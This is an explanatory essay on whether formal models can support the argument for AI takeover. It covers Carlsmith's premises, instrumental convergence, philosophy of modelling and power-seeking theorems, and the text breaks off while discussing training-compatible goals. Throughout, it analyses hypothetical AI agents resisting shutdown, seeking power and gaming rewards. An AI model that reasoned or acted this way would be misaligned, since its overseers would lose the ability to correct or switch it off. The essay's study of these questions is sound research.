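# What mathematical models can show about the risk of AI takeover

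## The takeover argument and the demand for a model of it

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse it. No takeover has happened, so there are no past cases to count, and the people who think it a serious danger have mostly made their case in prose. Some have also offered mathematical work, including theorems about what goal-seeking machines would do, games between a machine and the person who can switch it off, chains of probabilities, forecasts of how fast AI might improve itself, and simulations. People disagree about whether any of this amounts to a model of takeover in the way that epidemiologists have models of an epidemic.

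In May 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen discussed AI risk on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people whether there was "any actual mathematical model" of "how the world is supposed to end". He said there are many models of COVID and climate change, some of them with data, and that people can look at a model and judge it for themselves before researchers test it against data. For AI, he said, after some twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* transcribes his remarks ("X-risk" is short for existential risk).

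The modest demand here is to write the assumptions down where other people can argue with them ("Show us your models"). Almost any formal model would meet it, however unrealistic. The comparison to COVID and climate implies a much stiffer demand, because those models can be checked against observations of the thing they describe. The same forum post links to a prediction market on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge, by 15 October 2023, that someone had developed "an actual mathematical model of AI X-Risk". That rule made one economist's judgment the test but left open what the judgment should depend on.

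According to the episode description Cowen shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argues that people worried about AI need a more convincing case, and that they are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

### The argument in six steps

A model of takeover would have to model a particular story of how it happens. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the most explicit version, in six premises about the period up to 2070. The short labels below come from a critic, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

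| Step | Claim, assuming all the earlier steps | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that plan, and that understand what power would do for their plans | Technology |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | Motives, of people |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways in actual use are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | Technology |
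| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | Motives, of machines |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Strategy |
| Catastrophe | That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | Value |

Because of the words "assuming all the earlier steps", the fifth step is about whether humans would fail to stop machines that have already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, rather than whether machines will disempower humanity at all. These conditions become essential when Carlsmith goes on to assign a probability to each step. Thorstad restates the premises without the conditions, which makes them easier to read but also makes the later ones sound bolder than Carlsmith's.

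The steps require different kinds of evidence, and critics dispute different steps. Some doubt the first because they think nobody will be able to build machines this capable by 2070. Others question what "disempowerment" covers in the fifth, and whether the worst version of it will happen. A few philosophers deny the last step, and no theorem about machines could settle that dispute. They argue, for instance, that a world is no worse because people who could have existed never do, or that humanity's artificial successors might be wiser than humanity.

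The fifth step sounds the most like science fiction. Carlsmith takes it seriously because a planning system that had a use for power would work against the people who wanted to contain it, whereas contamination from a melted-down reactor is hard to clean up but does not resist them. Whether the system would win depends on strategic factors such as how quickly AI abilities rise, whether smaller failures give warning, and how well people correct the problems they notice.

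### Agents, goals and expected utility

Most of the mathematics concerns the fourth step and relies on a few concepts from economics and computer science. An *agent* is a system that uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that learns how a game works to plan its moves, as an agent, but not thermostats or forest fires. Agents in this sense need not be conscious or have feelings.

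To calculate with an agent's goal, theorists turn it into a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as large as possible. Researchers who study machines that learn by trial and error usually speak of a *reward function*. When an action could lead to several outcomes, the agent weights the utility of each by its probability and adds them up:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

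Take a chess robot whose utility is the number of games it goes on to play, and an operator who is about to switch it off. (The numbers are invented.) If the robot does nothing, it plays no more games, for an expected utility of 0. If it tries to block the switch, it has a 10% chance of success and 1,000 more games, and a 90% chance of failure and none:

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100

So the robot tries to block the switch, although its utility function doesn't include survival. Suppose the designers subtract 200 from the utility of every outcome in which the robot has tried to block the switch. With a 10% chance of success, the expected utility of trying is 0.1 × 800 + 0.9 × (−200) = −100, and the robot leaves the switch alone. If its chance of success rises to 30%, the expected utility becomes 0.3 × 800 + 0.7 × (−200) = 100, and it tries to block the switch again. The penalty deters the robot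 only when its chance of success is low.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a reason to expect a real AI system to behave like this calculation. He cites a theorem from economics that an agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles burning fuel. He argues that an AI system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. Carlsmith deliberately does not rely on this argument. He requires only that a system's behaviour be close enough to planning for its objectives to help predict what it does, and he says explicitly that the system need not maximise expected utility. A model with a perfectly maximising agent therefore assumes something that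 the verbal argument does not, so refuting the model on that ground would not refute the verbal argument.

Carlsmith uses *misalignment* to mean unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent, but it would be misaligned if it competently pursued something its designers did not want. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways in which training can produce misalignment. First, designers may reward the wrong thing. One group rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles, collecting points and never winning. Second, a system may learn the wrong objective even when the reward is suitable. A system that learned to pick up shields in a world with monsters kept picking them up in a world without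 monsters. The second case also shows how trained systems can differ from agents in mathematical models, which pursue their reward function by stipulation. A trained system may end up pursuing something that only accompanied reward during training.

Such examples may not generalize far. Thorstad objects that they come from very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean far better. He told GPT-4o, which was not a leading model even then, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. I think this is fair evidence that the model understands what people mean, but rather weak evidence about how it would act, since it only answered a hypothetical question.

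### Instrumental convergence

Misaligned behaviour can be harmful without leading to a takeover. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town suffer, but the system doesn't try to keep control of the grid when engineers come to fix it. The step from flawed goals to a struggle for control depends on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any final goal and so will be widely pursued.

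In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) defined "drives" as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have drives to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized the case for self-protection by saying that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it will play no chess once it is off.

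Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and stated it more carefully. It holds that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People with very different aims file tax returns, for example, without having a drive to do so. He also allowed for exceptions. A software agent that can copy itself may place little value on any one copy and a great deal on whether its goals persist, and an agent might even change its own goals, say to make a promise credible. He also proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so greater intelligence would not by itself bring kinder aims.

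Thorstad's criticism starts with the word "implying" in Bostrom's sentence. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent may not pursue it, because agents have many goals and weigh them against each other. Thorstad remarks that money would serve many of his purposes, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. The takeover argument needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The chess robot calculation supports the claim that power is useful, but it supports the claim that an agent will pursue power only if the agent has a single goal and nothing to weigh against it.

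Carlsmith has a partial answer. Most people never try to found a billion-dollar company, since the effort is rarely worth it, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Human restraint may depend a lot on rough equality with other humans, along with laws and conscience, and a far more capable machine might face fewer of these checks. Still, he treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could fail, for instance if training reliably produced systems that never consider plans for gaining power, and he says his own abstractions might mislead in this part of the argument. So Thorstad's gap is real, and a model meant to support the fourth step has to include assumptions about what else its agents value and how easily they can get power.

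### Four questions in one demand

Someone who asks for a model of takeover may want to know whether it could happen at all, by what mechanism, how likely it is, or when. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. The chess robot example illustrates a mechanism for resisting shutdown but gives no probability that anyone will build such a robot. Bales and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047. This is an estimate of when a capability might arrive, and it doesn't cover how a takeover would happen or who would end up in control. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether his claims were right. He says that the main arguments do not depend on the date, so showing that the date was wrong would not refute the mechanism.

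Cowen's wording covers more than one of the four. When he asks for a model of the "process" by which the world ends, he is asking for a mechanism. Testing the model against data also requires someone to specify under what conditions the mechanism operates and how strongly, because without those details it yields no prediction to check. More recently, Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that Cowen has been challenging the worriers to make predictions that people could invest on. Such predictions depend mainly on likelihood and timing, so a person could have a sound account of the mechanism and still have no trade to recommend.

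The existing models divide along similar lines. Power-seeking theorems, and related results about agents with unknown goals, concern the mechanism at the fourth step. They describe for how many goals, or with what probability, the best action keeps an agent's options open. Off-switch games add a human as a second player to the chess robot's situation and are used to find conditions under which the robot would let the human switch it off. Probability chains cover all six steps, assigning each a probability instead of modeling its mechanism, to estimate how likely the whole scenario is. Forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, address when and how abruptly the capabilities might arrive. Simulations run several of these processes together to try to show how machines and people would respond to one another.

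## What scientific models can be used to show

These models are all far simpler than the world. Their machines have a single goal, and their people have one or two choices. Rejecting them for that reason would also mean rejecting much of biology, economics and epidemiology, where researchers routinely learn from models they know to be false.

In philosophy of science, a model's *target* is the part of the world that the modeller wants to learn about. An *idealisation* is an assumption that the modeller knows is false of the target but makes to keep the model simple. The ecologist Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, compared models with maps. Places that touch on a map also touch in reality, but the colours are arbitrary, and a microscope would reveal only the fibres of the paper. People who read maps know which features to trust, but Levins warned that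 this is not always obvious with a mathematical model.

### Simplifying for a purpose

Levins argued that modeling several species that compete and evolve in a changing environment, without simplifying, might take 100 simultaneous differential equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each. The equations were too much for the computers of 1966. Faster computers have eased that problem, but the solution would still be, as Levins also warned, a combination of parameters too complicated to mean anything to the person reading it.

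Levins wanted models to be general, realistic and precise, but held that nobody can maximise all three at once, so modellers give something up. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few quantities that mattered for one population over a short period, and got precise predictions about that population alone. Physicists who moved into ecology tended to give up realism, writing exact and very general equations for predators and prey that ignored time lags and crowding. Levins gave up precision. He assumed only that one quantity rises with another, or that a curve bends a certain way, and predicted only which of two groups of species would have more of something.

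In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Orzack and Sober (1993) disputed that these trade-offs are unavoidable. Levins replied that he had described tendencies among working biologists and had not meant his list to be exhaustive.

Whether a simplification is legitimate depends on the question. The founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, although they knew environments change. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect will lie between the effects of a constant 0.001 and a constant 0.01, so the false assumption could hardly change their answer. The same assumption would ruin a model of how species adapt to variable environments, which is what Levins studied.

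The philosopher Wendy Parker generalized this in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020). She argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than by how closely it resembles its target overall. Adequacy also depends on who will use the model, how, and in what circumstances. A climate model might be good enough to estimate global warming but useless for predicting rainfall in one valley. Even a very accurate model is no help if it takes longer to run than its user can wait.

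### Schelling's checkerboard

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how individuals' choices could produce segregated neighbourhoods. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he scattered 138 counters of two kinds at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. A counter stays where it is if at least half of the counters on the eight squares around it are of its own kind. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition.

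If two of a counter's five neighbours are like it, its share of like neighbours is 40%, so it moves. The move may make an old or new neighbour discontented, so counters keep moving until all are content.

At the start, 43 counters were discontented, and on average about half of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind. Schelling moved the counters by hand. When he worked from the centre of the board outwards, the share of like neighbours rose to about five-sixths for one kind and four-fifths for the other, and the proportion of counters with no neighbours of the other kind rose from about 10% to about 40%. The separation was sharper when he started from the top left corner.

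The moves produce the sorting. The rule did not require it, since alternating the two kinds like the squares of a chessboard would have given every counter an even mix of neighbours, which was enough to keep it content. A higher demand makes more counters discontented at the start. Each counter that moves ends up among more of its own kind and gives each of them another like neighbour. With a higher demand, the moves also make more of the previously content counters discontented. These effects compound, so segregation rises steeply as the demand goes from about 35% to 50%.

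Schelling found only slight segregation when people demanded that about one-third of their neighbours be like them. They ended up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, compared with four or more when they demanded one-half. Some later accounts, such as Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000), give a different impression. Sugden describes a version from Schelling's 1978 book, played on an eight-by-eight board, and offers one-third as an example of the rule. He tried the game on a computer and confirmed a very strong tendency towards sharp segregation, even with quite weak demands. The set-ups differ, and Schelling warned that his own samples were too small for serious generalisation, but a claim that mild preferences are enough to segregate a city should still specify how mild they are.

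### Possible mechanisms and actual causes

Schelling's result is a *how-possibly result*. It shows one way segregation could come about, without showing that it does or did come about that way. Sharp segregation does not require residents to strongly prefer living among their own kind if it can also arise among people who only want to avoid being in a local minority. One example is enough to establish this, even an artificial one, as long as it really is possible. This is useful because people had tended to treat sharp segregation as a sign of strong preferences.

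The model cannot explain why any particular city is segregated. Schelling deliberately left out organised exclusion, legal or illegal, and the process that leads rich and poor to live apart. He acknowledged that both might matter more than individual choice. He also doubted that his numbers matched anything in the real world. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notes on *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation in America.

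Another of Schelling's experiments shows why the final pattern isn't enough to identify the process that produced it. He gave the counters a new rule, which required each to have three neighbours of its own kind, regardless of how many it had of the other kind. Just over 75% of neighbours still ended up alike, and the board looked about as segregated as one where the rule required half of each counter's neighbours to be of its own kind. Someone who saw only the finished boards could not tell which rule had produced which. To find out what happened in a real city, a researcher would need evidence about the process, such as who moved, what they wanted, and which homes landlords and lenders denied them.

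Philosophers have often treated how-possibly models as a step towards explaining what actually happened. In the 2025 collection *Modeling the Possible*, Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues object that this neglects models meant to explore things that have not happened and may never happen.

Modellers can also exploit the ambiguity. *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* (Sugden, 2023) discusses theorists who present a model as the explanation of some real phenomenon, then retreat to calling it a "proof of concept" when they meet an audience that knows the evidence. They return to the bolder claim in front of a less critical audience. Sugden calls this bad faith. He thinks Schelling's text can be read either way, but that Schelling was at least saying that his explanation may be true, and so was worth investigating.

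### Robustness

A model's result may come from the mechanism being studied or from one of the model's simplifications. Levins proposed building several models that share the mechanism but simplify in different ways. If they agree, the result is *robust*, meaning that it doesn't depend on the simplifications particular to any one model.

His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to cope with a wide range of conditions. He derived it from one model with two distinct environments and another with a continuous range of them. In both, he ignored genetics and only calculated which population would do best, so he also built a model of a single gene with two variants and got a similar result.

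He contrasted this with the claim that species with a higher natural rate of increase have smaller populations on average. Biologists could derive it from the standard equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r is the rate of increase and K is the number that the environment can support. In this equation a high r speeds up growth when the population is below K, but it also speeds up the crash when the population is above K. Nobody had intended r to mean that, and it may not be true of real animals. Levins also pointed out that the result can reverse if predators remove a fraction p of the population, which adds the term −px. Setting the rate of change to zero, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), provided that r is greater than p. This number goes up as r goes up.

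Sometimes part of a result is robust and part of it isn't. Sugden's other main example is a model of the used-car market that George Akerlof published in 1970. Quality, measured in money, is spread evenly from zero upwards. Owners know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Any car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price p, only the owners of cars worth p or less will sell, so the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner. To a buyer it is worth

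1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

which is less than the price. The same holds at every price, so nobody buys a car, although every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof then supposed that owners were as ignorant as buyers and changed nothing else, and trade resumed. The difference in information is therefore essential to the result.

It isn't sufficient, though. If cars were worth 2.5 times as much to buyers as to sellers, the average car on sale at price p would be worth 1.25p to buyers, and they would buy. The complete collapse of trade therefore depends on a number that Akerlof picked for convenience. A weaker finding holds with either number. Owners of the best cars won't sell at any price below what those cars are worth to them, which lowers the average quality on sale. Since people do buy used cars, only something like the weaker finding could be true of the real market.

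Orzack and Sober asked why robustness, or agreement among models, should count as evidence about the world, when it may only reflect something the models have in common. Anya Plutynski's *Strategies of model building in population genetics* defends robustness analysis as close enough to confirmation in that field. Both sides have a point. If a result still holds when a modeller replaces the checkerboard's squares with hexagons, it does not depend on squares. But if every version of the model assumes that people can move wherever they like, agreement among the versions is no evidence about a city where people can't.

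Sugden makes the related complaint that this kind of reasoning "remains in the world of models". Trying out more boards gives him confidence about boards he hasn't tried, but he still needs some reason to think that cities are like boards.

### From the model to the world

Sugden distinguishes three inferences that a modeller might draw. Suppose that in the model, a dislike of being heavily outnumbered causes segregation. If the modeller knows that people in real cities have this dislike and that the cities are segregated, they may infer that the dislike causes the segregation. If they know only that people have the dislike, they may predict segregation. If they know only that the cities are segregated, they may infer the dislike. Schelling's experiment with indifferent counters is a good reason to distrust the third inference, because quite different preferences led to much the same pattern.

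None of these inferences is a deduction. Sugden compares them to expecting segregation in Cleveland after seeing it in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit, which is reasonable if similar forces operate in all of them. He sees no reason in principle why an imaginary city could not take Baltimore's place in the inference. He argues that we can have more confidence in the inference the more *credible* the model is as an account of how the world could be. He means credible in the way a realistic novel is, with invented people and events that fit together and fit what we know about how things happen.

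Other philosophers have taken up a more modest version of this idea, in which a model's credibility is evidence only that its result is possible. Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, argues that even this version still needs a defence. People can imagine impossible things, such as silver with an atomic number other than 47, and coherent stories can describe them. She mentions an early science-fiction story about a disturbance in the ether, the medium that physicists once believed carried light. A reader who didn't know that physicists had abandoned the ether would have had no reason to find the story incredible. So if a story or model only has to be coherent to be credible, its credibility may be no guide to what is possible.

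Sjölin Wirling accepts that the person judging a model must know the relevant facts, but asks which facts those are and how modellers come to know them. Knowing the laws of nature isn't enough. Nobody doubted that segregation without strong preferences is compatible with physics. Schelling's readers wanted to know whether it is possible for people and housing markets somewhat like ours, and the social sciences have few dependable laws that could answer this. Researchers also tend to use toy models, which are very simple and highly idealised, precisely where no established theory exists to guide their judgment.

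In *Two epistemological challenges regarding hypothetical modeling*, Tan (2022) adds that some well-known models describe impossible things. A standard model of predators and prey treats populations as continuous quantities, so it allows tiny fractions of an animal. Tan also points out that modellers can correct a model of a real system by comparing it with that system, but can't do this for a model of something that has never existed.

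The fractional animals are a less serious problem than the lack of a comparison. An ecologist can use the equations to argue that predation could make populations rise and fall without claiming that a hundredth of a fox could exist. The ecologist does need to check that the cycles are robust, meaning that they still occur when the animals come in whole numbers. Tan thinks the most promising answer to the lack of a comparison is to treat such models as being about actual things after all. Sjölin Wirling proposes something similar in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, in which a model stands in for a real system that it resembles in the relevant respects, so what happens in the model is evidence of what could happen to the system.

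On this view, the evidence that something is possible comes from the model's resemblance to the world, which researchers can check piece by piece. For Schelling's model, they can ask residents what mix of neighbours they would accept and find out whether unhappy residents can afford to move. A model that merely seems plausible to its readers provides much weaker evidence, especially if it describes something none of them has seen.

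### Checking a model against observations

Scientists use the word *validation* for checking a model's output against observations of its target. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz objected to the word because it suggests that a model that passes the check must be true. They argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning establish that it is true, because such systems are open. A geologist who models groundwater, for example, never knows every property of the rock or everything that will enter the system from outside. A match between output and observations can support a model only partially, because two errors may have cancelled out or a quite different model may fit equally well.

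This limits certainty more than it limits evidence. Weather forecasters cannot prove that tomorrow's forecast is right, but they know roughly how often they are wrong because they have compared thousands of earlier forecasts with the weather that followed. A model of an event that has never happened has no such record, so its users have to test its assumptions separately or derive other predictions from it that they can check sooner. Levins thought that no model was simply true, and he judged every model by whether it generated good testable hypotheses about important problems.

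### A test for any model

These arguments suggest four things to ask about a model, whoever offers it and whatever it is about:

1. Which claim does it support: one about possibility, mechanism, likelihood or timing?
2. Which assumptions carry the result?
3. Does the result survive changes to those assumptions, and to the ones that were only there for convenience?
4. Which observation would count against it?

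The test works on the kind of model that Cowen offered as an example to people worried about AI. The simplest models of an epidemic divide a population into people who can still catch the disease, people who have it, and people who are immune. Suppose that one case would infect three others if nobody were immune. When a fraction s of the population can still catch the disease, one case infects 3s others. The number of cases grows while 3s is greater than 1, so it stops growing once two-thirds of the population are immune.

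The claim is about when growth stops, so it doesn't predict the date of a town's first case or the number of hospital beds needed. The figure of two-thirds depends on the assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If sociable people tend to catch the disease first, the people most likely to spread it become immune early, and growth stops sooner. The exact figure then changes, but growth can still stop before everyone has been infected. Cases that kept rising after four-fifths of the population had become immune would count against the model with these numbers. Epidemiologists would still have to find out which assumption had failed, since immunity might have faded or a new variant might spread more easily.

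Observations that count against a how-possibly result are harder to find. Evidence that landlords alone had segregated a city would refute the claim that Schelling's mechanism segregated that city, but not the claim that it could segregate some city. To undermine the weaker claim, a critic would have to show that people lack the preferences the model assumes or cannot act on them, or that the result disappears when the model's board is more like real streets.

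## Theorems that count how many goals favour seeking power

The chess robot resists its operator because it can't play chess once it is switched off. A sceptic could object that the goal was chosen to suit the conclusion, since a robot whose goal was to be off would press the switch itself. Power-seeking theorems address this objection by counting how many goals, out of a defined set, favour keeping options open.

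Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the model that most of these theorems build on in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, in response to a dispute. Some researchers expected intelligent machines to seek power whatever their goals were, while others thought this fear came from imagining machines with human instincts. Turner and colleagues wanted to find out what follows from the structure of a situation alone, without assuming any instincts.

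### States, actions and rewards

The agent acts in a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of making a series of choices. The model has a finite set of states that the world can be in, a finite set of actions, and a probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. The reward function assigns a reward to each state, and the agent receives that reward at every step it spends there.

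A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state. To compare policies, the agent adds up the rewards it expects, shrinking each one by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

value = R(first state) + γ × R(second state) + γ² × R(third state) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 arriving ten steps from now is worth about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. An *optimal* policy has the highest value of any policy, so an agent that follows one never makes a mistake.

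In these models, shutdown is a state that the agent can enter but never leave. The agent keeps receiving that state's reward even though it is off, so a goal can make shutdown the best outcome.

### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by asking how well an agent starting from a given state could do, on average, if its reward function might be any of a large set:

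power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value from the state − reward of the state itself)

The definition subtracts the state's own reward because the agent did not choose where it started. The factor in front turns a total into something like a reward per step, so that the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state gets the same reward for ever, which averages 1/2, so the state's power is 1/2. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states will pick the one with the higher reward. The larger of the two rewards averages 2/3, so the state it chooses from has power 2/3. With three states to choose from, the power is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n + 1).

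This kind of power needn't involve other people. A hermit who finds a second path out of the forest gains power in this sense.

### What "most" means

These averages depend on how the rewards are distributed. If every reward function in the set gave a high reward to shutdown and nothing to any other state, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted results that didn't depend on such a choice, so they compared each reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same numbers to the states in every possible way. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, for any starting set of numbers, at least as many arrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

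Suppose a machine must choose one of four permanent outcomes: shutdown, A, B or C. Their rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order.

| Arrangement | Shutdown | A | B | C | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| Swap shutdown with A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Swap shutdown with B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| Swap shutdown with C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | C |

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 arrangements, and shutdown has the highest reward in six of them. Each of those six turns into three arrangements that favour staying on, as in the table, and no arrangement appears twice. So 18 of the 24 favour staying on. The same is true of any four different numbers, and with 99 alternatives to shutdown the share would be 99 in 100.

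The machine avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 arrangements, but this implies a 75% chance of avoiding shutdown only if we assume that every arrangement is equally likely.

### The two theorems

The first theorem is that states with more options tend to have more power. One state has more options than another if, after relabelling the states, everything the agent could do from the second has a counterpart in the first, and the first also offers something extra. The proof follows the same reasoning as the table. Whenever an arrangement of rewards gives the second state more power, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives the first more power, so the second never has more power in a majority of arrangements.

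The second theorem is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. If two actions lead into separate regions, and the larger region contains a relabelled copy of the smaller, then moving into the larger region is optimal for at least as many arrangements as moving into the smaller one, however patient the agent is. The theorem applies only if the agent has no other way into either region, so it does not cover cases where the agent can take a step and then come back.

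Few realistic environments match so neatly, so Turner and colleagues proved a broader version for γ = 1, where the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. This version compares only the places where the agent could end up. It implies their shutdown result, which is that if the agent could settle permanently in at least two states other than shutdown, more arrangements favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown than favour shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who meets a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

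An extremely patient agent can resist shutdown even if it only slightly prefers to stay on. Suppose staying on gives the agent 0.01 more reward per step than shutdown, and it loses 0.5 once if it resists the operator. With γ = 0.9, the advantage of staying on totals 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, so the agent lets the operator switch it off. With γ = 0.99, the advantage totals 1, so the agent resists. With γ = 1, no one-off loss would deter it. The theorem counts an arrangement as favouring survival however slight the preference is.

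Turner and colleagues give an example in which optimal agents usually don't seek power, which shows that power-seeking is not true of them by definition. One road leads to three final outcomes and has a power of 3/4. Another leads to only two of the three and has a power of 2/3, but it gets there more directly. If the rewards are random, the second road is the better choice two times in three, because going through the more powerful position is usually a detour.

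### Loops and chance

The shutdown result requires other states in which the agent could remain. Suppose instead that a machine that stays on must alternate forever between two states, so its long-run reward is the average of theirs. Suppose also that shutdown and these two states have rewards of 10, 6 and 0, in any order. Shutdown is better if its reward is 10, because the other two average 3, or if its reward is 6, because the other two average 5. Staying on is better only if shutdown's reward is 0. Each case covers two of the six possible arrangements, so four favour shutdown. If the 6 is changed to a 4, four of the six favour staying on. We therefore cannot make a general claim about what "most" arrangements favour here, even though staying on leads to two states and shutdown to only one.

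Chance can have the same effect. If staying on leads with equal probability to one of two permanent states, the machine again compares shutdown with an average, and the calculation gives the same result. The theorems allow for chance, but the probabilities on the two sides of the comparison have to match. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to meet when the probabilities are irregular. They also note that in most real tasks an agent can't see the full state of the world, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They still expected their main conclusions to apply, but wrote that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent machines would seek power.

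### Agents that make mistakes

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the agent only needs to be *retargetable*, not optimal. An agent is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its utility function, changes which outcome it brings about. If each setting that leads to shutdown has n rearrangements that lead elsewhere, with no overlaps, then at least n times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it. In the example with four outcomes, n is 3, and 18 settings avoid shutdown while 6 lead to it. Turner and colleagues had previously proved only "at least as many", and had left open whether more possible swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency.

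Even an agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the four outcomes at random will avoid shutdown three times in four, provided it can reach the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. An agent that heads for shutdown whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects items such as keys and swords while avoiding traps. They imagine rewarding an agent for the items it holds at the end. An algorithm that can explore several rooms might learn to stay in the first room for a key if keys are worth more than swords, and to leave for a sword if the values are swapped. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room under any such rewards, so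 nobody could retarget it to leave by changing them. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better algorithms would generally be more retargetable. On this account, the systems of 2022 were safe to switch off because they couldn't learn anything as complicated as resisting, rather than because they had no incentive to resist.

In the same game, the conclusion depends heavily on what one counts. The agent has five possible first moves. If the settings attach rewards to the moves, four-fifths of the arrangements favour a move other than "down". If every move except "down" is fatal, counting moves suggests that most agents would die at once, while counting the endings they could reach suggests that most would survive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over final outcomes the more worrying kind. They also consider it the more useful kind, because people want machines they can direct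 towards many different results.

### Goals that fit the training record

None of this describes how an agent comes to have a goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start with *training-compatible* goals, which are those for which everything the agent did in training was the best thing to do. In the game CoinRun, for example, designers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

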